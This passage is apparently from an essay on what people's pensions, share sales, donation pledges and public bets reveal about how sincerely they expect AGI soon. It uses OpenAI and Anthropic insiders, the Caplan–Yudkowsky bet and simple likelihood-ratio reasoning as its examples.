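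Some people use their AI forecast to plan their work but not their personal finances. One person who works on detecting dangerous pathogens thought AI might seriously change society within two to five years, and considered this when planning their research. They still saved for retirement, and bought solar panels after looking at past investment returns and electricity prices. They reasoned that their savings would make little difference if everyone became rich or died. They suspected that markets were underestimating AI, but hadn't bought any shares because they couldn't tell which companies would win. They thought the solar panels might have been a mistake because they could no longer use that money for anything else.

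Stated plans are weaker evidence than actual purchases. A reader of Denkenberger's post intended to buy "AGI stock" as insurance against losing their job, but only once they had some money to save. Young people often lack savings, so they may not be able to act on a forecast however strongly they believe it.

### Share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

Staff at AI companies have far more money at stake, and outsiders often treat their share sales as signs of what they really expect. Staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares at a set price.

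Goldman (2024) reported that roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees would be able to sell shares to the Japanese investment group SoftBank at $210 each, when the company was valued at $157 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in a second sale, completed in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. People who sold shares in the first sale missed most of that rise.

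OpenAI authorized the sale of up to $10.3 billion in shares in 2025, and about a third of that limit went unused. Newsio (2025) reports that people inside OpenAI saw this as a vote of confidence in the company. They may be right, but the limit doesn't show how much any individual owned or could sell. Only people who had held shares for more than two years could take part, which excluded recent hires regardless of their beliefs.

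In February 2026, Anthropic was working on a tender offer for some employees at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Its IPO nine months later valued it at more than four times as much.

| Sale | Sellers | Amount sold | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | About 400 current and former staff | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
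| OpenAI, October 2025 | Current and former staff | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| Anthropic's IPO, November 2026 | Seven founders | $1.96 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Anthropic on the stock market, from 19 November 2026 | Staff and other insiders | Unknown, up to 315 million shares at first | Varies with the share price |

Anthropic's founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO, for about $280 million. This was about 1.4% of what Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026) that each founder kept 237 to 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion the day after trading began.

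Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, suggests that the founders "saw the writing on the wall", but admits that nobody can determine their motives. The founders can't have been reacting to the fall in the share price, because the company had disclosed their planned sale by 10 November, nine days before trading began. Keeping almost 99% of their shares would also be odd if they expected a collapse, although a much larger sale might have scared off other investors.

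We know much less about everyone else at Anthropic. Ordinary employees don't have to report their trades, so outsiders can't tell how many sold the 10% of their shares they could sell on the first day. They weren't allowed to sell the other 90%, so we can't infer confidence from their keeping it. Anthropic's eight officers and directors must report their trades. By 26 November none had reported selling on the open market, and one director, Chris Liddell, had bought about $5 million of shares at the IPO price.

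### Selling without losing faith in AI

Like the engineer in the earlier example, people may sell shares to diversify even if they expect their company to do extremely well. Suppose an employee has all their wealth in company shares and sees a 60% chance that the shares triple and a 40% chance that they fall by 80%. On average, the employee expects the shares to be worth 1.88 times as much. Under log utility, they should still sell 45% of the shares and hold the proceeds in cash. It would be wrong to infer from that sale that the employee expected the shares to fall.

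Taxes can also force people to sell. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91. Someone who uses 10,000 of these when the shares trade at $83 pays $29,100 for shares worth $830,000. If they owe 40% tax on the gain, they pay about another $320,000. Unless they have other money, they have to sell about 4,200 of the shares to cover both.

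An employee with short timelines could also sell shares because they fear a catastrophe, or keep some because they fear losing their wages. So even a complete record of sales wouldn't show which employees expected AGI soon.

### Pledges to give shares away

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation program, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. The technology news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company at a share price of $95.

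The pledges are roughly 9% of the staff's combined equity when both are valued at the same share price. Compton (2026) puts that equity at $232 billion in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. The 9% is an average across staff who pledged nothing and others who may have pledged most of their shares.

The match gives employees a strong incentive to donate, whatever they think about AGI. A long-serving employee who gives up $100,000 of shares can direct $400,000 to charity. Some employees may be giving because they think money will be most useful before AGI, which was Kaufman's reason for his large donations in 2025. Others may have wanted to support a charity for years but never had this much money before.

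How quickly donors get money to charities may be better evidence of their timelines than how much they pledge. Someone who expects a catastrophe by 2030 should want a charity to have the money soon. But many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). After that, they can put them into donor-advised funds, which let donors give up the money now and choose the charities later. These funds have no yearly minimum for grants, so a donation could stay in one until after AGI arrives. Adam Nash expects young AI workers to give faster than earlier donors, though his company, Daffy, runs such funds and would benefit commercially if they gave through it.

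Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. The company's registration filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. They can't yet sell most of their shares. Their pledges and the sale of 1.4% of their shares in 2026 therefore don't show whether any of them will give away nearly everything or later change their mind.

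### Small adjustments and little sign of heavy debt

Most of the people described here made small changes. They paid less into a pension, spent somewhat more or bought some AI shares. Several kept saving in case AGI came late or took their job. None of the people described mentioned borrowing to spend more before AGI. The best-documented heavy borrower, the hedge fund Situational Awareness, used its loans to invest.

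These choices carry very different risks. Someone who cuts their pension contributions from $10,000 to $5,000 a year for five years saves $25,000 less, ignoring interest and any lost match, but owes nothing. Someone who takes out the $50,000 loan described earlier has to repay $7,450 a year for ten years, even if they lose their job. A 30% chance of AGI within a decade can be enough to persuade someone to cut their contributions, but people usually need to be much more confident to borrow. Heavy borrowing could be more common than these accounts suggest, though, because people may be less willing to tell strangers about their debts than about their pensions.

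People who change their finances dramatically get more attention than those who change nothing. The post about pensions partly corrected for this, because it prompted replies from readers who were still contributing. But those readers also belonged to a community that discusses AGI constantly. These accounts are unlikely to include people outside it, such as a nurse who privately expects AGI by 2030.

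Many of the people in these accounts are young or well paid, which could also explain their financial choices. A 25-year-old may have a small pension because they are paying off student loans. An engineer earning $300,000 can pay the minimum into a pension and still save $100,000 elsewhere. To isolate the effect of the forecast, we would need to compare each person with someone of the same age and income who doesn't expect AGI soon.

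Most of the personal accounts are also several years old. The person in their twenties who worried less about retirement savings wrote when AI could do far less than it can now. They may since have stopped saving entirely, or bought a house and started a pension, but nobody has published a follow-up.

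## What personal finances reveal about sincerity

People often judge whether forecasters mean what they say by looking at what they do with their money. A person's revealed belief is the one their costly choices suggest, which may differ from the one they state. Many people who really expect AGI soon, say by 2030, would still pay into a pension, so observers have to work out how strong a sign this is that a forecaster expects an ordinary future.

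### How far one choice should move an observer

An observer needs to estimate how likely the choice would be if the person meant the forecast, and how likely it would be if they didn't. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and the observer then updates like this:

new odds of sincerity = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 60% of sincere believers keep paying into a pension, compared with 80% of people who make the same forecast without meaning it. These figures are invented, since nobody has surveyed either group. The likelihood ratio for someone who keeps paying is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, so an observer who started with even odds should now put the chance that the person is sincere at about 43%. If the person had stopped paying, the ratio would be 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2, and the chance would rise to about 67%.

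How much a pension counts against a forecaster's sincerity depends heavily on how many sincere believers keep theirs. If 75% do, learning that a forecaster has one lowers the chance that they are sincere only from 50% to 48%. If 20% do, the chance falls to 20%. People who call a forecaster a hypocrite for having a pension are in effect assuming that hardly any sincere believer would have one.

That assumption is wrong for many forecasts. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) points out that a 10% chance of extinction leaves almost a 90% chance that people will still be here. If savings stay useful when humanity survives, the saving formula under log utility implies that the $60,000 worker from earlier should cut annual savings from $20,000 to about $18,600, a change too small for any observer to detect.

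Rare choices, such as borrowing heavily, reveal much more about people's sincerity when they make them than when they don't. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) that people who took AI doom seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years, but that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be doing so. As the earlier examples showed, though, even someone who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe in five years may gain no more from borrowing than from a 2.5% pay rise. If 5% of sincere believers and 2% of others borrow heavily, learning that someone has heavy debt raises the probability that they are sincere from 50% to 71%, while learning that they don't lowers it only to 49%.

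Observers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone might learn that a forecaster has a pension, a 30-year mortgage and a life insurance policy, give each a likelihood ratio of 0.75, and multiply them, starting from even odds, to get a 30% chance of sincerity. But all three may have the same cause, such as a cautious temperament or a worried spouse, in which case the second and third add little evidence.

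### Reading particular choices

| Choice | What it suggests | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps paying into a pension | Slight evidence against expecting savings to be useless soon | An employer match; AGI might come late; fear of losing wages; automatic enrollment |
| Stops paying into a pension | Expects extinction, or riches that reach everyone | Rent or a new roof; savings held elsewhere; dislike of locked accounts |
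| Borrows heavily to spend | Expects never to repay, or to find repayment easy | Illness, a lost job, impatience or poor planning |
| Buys AI shares | Expects AI companies to prosper, with or without AGI | Following a trend; owning an index fund; being paid in shares |
| Buys put options every year | Expects a visible crisis while markets still work | Fear of an ordinary crash or an AI bubble; a taste for gambling |
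| Gives up shares to leave a lab | Thinks the company is dangerous, or wants to criticize it freely | Disliking the job; having enough money already; a better offer |
| Changes career | Expects the old job to end, or wants to influence AGI | Boredom, better pay, or a move to another city |

People have proposed contradictory financial choices as proof of sincerity. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* collects four suggestions for how someone who fears an AI catastrophe could show they mean it: bet against the market, buy AI shares, spend more now, or stop saving for retirement. Someone who bought AI shares would fail Cowen's put-option test, and someone who bought only puts would look insincere to anyone who expects AI profits to soar before the disaster. An observer who doesn't decide beforehand which choice a forecast implies can find a reason to doubt almost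 anyone.

To decide this, the observer needs to know the person's estimated chance of catastrophe and their view of what money will be worth after AGI, as well as the date they expect it. The invented 60% in the pension example could be an average of two very different groups. Perhaps half of the sincere believers expect savings to be useless after AGI, and 35% of them keep their pensions. The other half fear losing their wages, and 85% of them keep theirs. The observer can find out which group the person is in by asking one more question. If the person fears losing their wages, the ratio for a kept pension becomes 85 ÷ 80, and the chance of sincerity rises slightly, to about 52%. If the person says everyone will be dead, the ratio is 35 ÷ 80 and the chance falls to 30%.

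Sincerity is also a matter of degree. Someone might say that AGI by 2030 is 50% likely, plan their savings as though it were 15% likely, and plan their research as though it were certain. That person at least partly believes AGI will arrive by 2030, but it's hard to say how strongly.

### The Caplan and Yudkowsky bet

A bet avoids several of these ambiguities because it names an event and a date, and nobody is enrolled in one automatically. Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, so Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky had the optimist pay first.

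In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan says he had to pay Yudkowsky $100 before February 2017. If unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. If Yudkowsky is right, he will have had the $100 to spend in the meantime.

For Yudkowsky this is a 13-year loan, and the interest rate is:

(200 ÷ 100)^(1/13) − 1 = 5.5% a year above inflation

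Accepting the bet suggests that Yudkowsky was willing to borrow $100 at 5.5%, which a person might do for many reasons. Agreeing to repay double would imply that he saw at least a 50% chance of doom if he otherwise valued spending equally in every year and had no cheaper way to get the money. But he could also have spent $100 of savings or borrowed from a bank, and extinction would have wiped out the bank loan as well. The bet is therefore worth more to a pessimist than a bank loan only if its rate is lower.

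The bet reveals even less about Caplan's estimate. If he had invested the $100 at 3% above inflation, he would have about $147 in 2030. The bet pays $200, and if the world ends he gets nothing either way. If he was going to save the $100 until 2030 anyway, and thought Yudkowsky was at least 73% likely to pay if the world survived, the bet was the better choice unless he was certain of extinction. Caplan calls the worry fanciful, but he also describes the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

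The bet also defines the end of the world narrowly. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, even if AI has ended all wages and taken control of every government. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AGI under their control to destroy the world. Someone who expects AI to leave humans alive but powerless could therefore be right and still lose the bet.

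The terms of the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky would much rather the world survived, and was trying to exploit Caplan's unbroken record of winning public bets to make that happen. This suggests that neither man treated the bet purely as a test of sincerity.

### Later bets, and their problems of trust, size and timing

Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has made two bets of the same kind. In 2024 an opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn agreed to repay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. That implies an interest rate of about 21% a year above inflation. In 2026 he accepted $250 from Caplan and will owe $500, also adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to January 2030. Caplan notes that this would double his money in less than four years, so the rate is at least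 19% a year.

Those rates are about as high as a credit card's. A bank loan would be a better deal for someone who only wanted to spend more before the end. Colbourn said that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, but that his main reason for the first bet was to show how serious he was. He also thought PauseAI could do far more good with the money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028. He put the chance of extinction before repayment at about 50%, so on average he expected to repay roughly what he had received.

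A public bet made to prove sincerity is still some evidence of it, because the bettor loses money if they are wrong. It is weaker evidence of the exact odds the bettor believes, since they may accept bad terms in exchange for attention. Nobody else took Caplan's offer between 2017 and 2026, but this doesn't show that other pessimists were bluffing, because they had little reason to borrow $250 on bad terms from a stranger who would blog about it.

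Prepayment also requires the optimist to trust that the pessimist will repay, possibly after spending everything in expectation of doom. Collateral would solve that problem, but if Colbourn had to lock up $500 until 2030 to receive $250 now, he would have $250 less to use in the years he expected to matter most. A house might serve as security without tying up cash, but Colbourn was told that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract.

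Bets about economic growth don't need prepayment, because the winner will usually be alive to collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the largest recent one. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, an ordinary recovery from a recession doesn't count. The bet breaks even at a 20% chance of such growth, which suggests that MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, but doesn't show by how much.

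In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet with a longer horizon. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. In dollars alone, Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six. But if he is four times as rich when he wins, then under log utility the $5,000 will do him as much good as $1,250 would today, and the break-even chance rises to 44%. If he is half as rich, it falls to 9%. To interpret the bet, an observer therefore needs to know which outcome Karnofsky thinks is more likely, as with a pension.

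MacAskill and his partners have less of this problem because their bet settles as soon as official figures show the growth. If they are only 15% richer by then, the break-even chance rises from 20% to about 22%. MacAskill's winnings would also go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, where they might be more useful than if he kept them.

Both growth bets depend on trust as well. MacAskill's group has put no money in escrow and describes the bet as an honor commitment backed by reputation. Caplan judges his own bet with Karnofsky, and no money is owed if either man dies, including in a catastrophe.

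A private experiment can avoid the problems of trust and publicity. Augenblick and colleagues paid Harold Camping's followers themselves, so nobody had to rely on a believer to repay a debt, and the followers' choices differed clearly from those of other Christians. The same design would work less well for AI. A person who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe over ten years should prefer $100 now to anything less than about $200 in ten years. But someone who has never thought about AGI should want at least $228 if they are repaying a personal loan at 8.6% above inflation.

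### Why sincere people may not act

Defaults explain a lot of financial behavior. When employers enroll staff in a pension automatically, a worker who does nothing keeps contributing. If 90% of people who sincerely expect short timelines stayed enrolled, compared with 95% of others, learning that someone has a pension would lower the probability that they are sincere only from 50% to 49%. An observer learns more from an active decision, such as raising contributions last month.

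Families make many of these decisions together. One parent may expect AGI by 2030 while the other thinks that is nonsense, and they may compromise by half-funding a college account. Even a single person may not want to tell their parents that they have stopped saving.

Weak will also often keeps people from acting on sincere beliefs. Smokers can believe that cigarettes will probably kill them and smoke anyway, and many people who think they should save more never do. Changing a pension takes paperwork and unpleasant thinking about death or unemployment. Someone who believes in short timelines may put that off for years, particularly if the best plan would leave them only slightly better off.

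History suggests that people can sincerely expect a catastrophe and still save for the future. Most Americans polled in 1981 expected nuclear war within a few years, but Americans went on saving. Some respondents may not have meant what they said, since they had nothing to lose by answering insincerely, but it seems unlikely that most of the country was lying.

People can also believe something without showing much feeling about it. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, asks why safety researchers have so much trouble convincing others that they are sincere. Buck Shlegeris, one such researcher, wrote in a long, careful post that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would kill or enslave people or otherwise wreck normal life. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic stated his estimate of extinction risk in what Wennerberg considers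 the tone of a fun fact. Such a belief would put Wennerberg at substantial risk of going mad, but Wennerberg still thinks the researchers mean what they say. In Wennerberg's account, they have trained themselves to stay calm, in a community that values measured thought.

People who expect AGI soon can plausibly be calm about it and still be sincere, especially if they have held the belief for years. Few people can stay terrified for a decade, and a cancer surgeon who speaks calmly about survival rates still believes them. Calm and having a pension are both weak evidence of insincerity because they are common among people who mean what they say.

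Wennerberg contrasts the researchers with the activists of Stop AI, some of whom have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates or lived in homeless shelters to keep campaigning. The activists clearly believe in the danger, but their sacrifices don't reveal how likely they think it is. Someone who saw only a 5% chance of extinction could decide that trying to prevent 400 million expected deaths was worth getting arrested.

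### Who gains when others believe

Some people have a financial motive to make forecasts they don't believe. Anthropic's employees owned shares worth an average of $44 million each at the IPO price, so if talk of imminent AGI raised that price by 1%, the average employee would gain $440,000 on paper.

Critics apply this suspicion to warnings as well as promises. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get very rich. Prediction Market Prof (2026), in *There’s a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All*, calls the insiders' extinction estimates "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for claims made without concern for whether they are true. Prediction Market Prof also guesses that AI labs are preparing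 to cut their spending on data centers and chips.

A motive is a reason to give someone's words less weight, but it isn't evidence that they are lying. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of people who believe AGI is near say so, whether or not they own AI shares. Suppose also that 10% of unbelievers without shares say so, and that the hope of profit leads 45% of unbelievers with shares to say it. If a speaker had a 50% chance of being a believer before making the forecast, that chance rises to 90% if they own no shares and to 67% if they do. The shareholder is still more likely than not to mean it, and may have bought the shares because of the belief.

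Warnings of extinction are also a risky way to promote a company, because they can lead to regulation and resignations and give opponents something to quote. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". The catastrophe warning in Anthropic's prospectus reveals little about whether the company is sincere, because companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list anything that might go badly wrong.

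Restraint that costs a company money would be better evidence that it believes its warnings. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the company to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour but chooses 90. If that is true, Anthropic is giving up a great deal of money for safety. But outsiders can't check how fast it could have gone, and its new shareholders will press it for profits.

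Anthropic also has to judge sincerity when it hires. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before the mission. But a candidate who cares only about money can easily guess the right answer, so the question probably doesn't identify many of them.

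Jacob Coxon's resignation is harder to fake, because he left two months before his shares vested. Someone hoping to profit from the publicity could have waited and kept the shares too. Like Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his OpenAI shares, the resignation is strong evidence that he meant his criticism of the company. It is weaker evidence of when he expects AGI, because a person could reasonably refuse to work for a reckless company whether they thought AGI was three years away or 20.

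Fund managers have especially mixed motives. Leopold Aschenbrenner put almost all his wealth into his fund, Situational Awareness, which few people would do for a forecast they didn't believe. But he also earns more if his forecasts attract investors. The fund gains, too, if other investors come to share his view and bid up the prices of its publicly traded shares, which Hedgeweek reports made up about 70% of the fund after Anthropic's IPO. Investing his own money is therefore better evidence of his sincerity than his November letter, in which he predicted superintelligence in 2028 while he was considering raising more money.

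### Sincere forecasts can be wrong

Even perfect evidence that someone sincerely expects AGI would not show whether it is coming. Camping's followers gave up money because they believed a prophecy that failed. Aschenbrenner's losses in July 2026 showed how much he had been willing to risk, but they did not show whether his date for superintelligence is right. A salesman who hasn't thought about AGI but tells every client it will arrive by 2030 could also turn out to be right.

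Sincerity matters more when a forecaster knows something other people don't. If an engineer who has tested an unreleased model says it can do most of her job, her listeners have to decide whether to trust her, and it helps to know that she gave up a bonus so she could retrain. When a forecaster works from published data, other people can check the data and the forecaster's past predictions without looking into the forecaster's finances.
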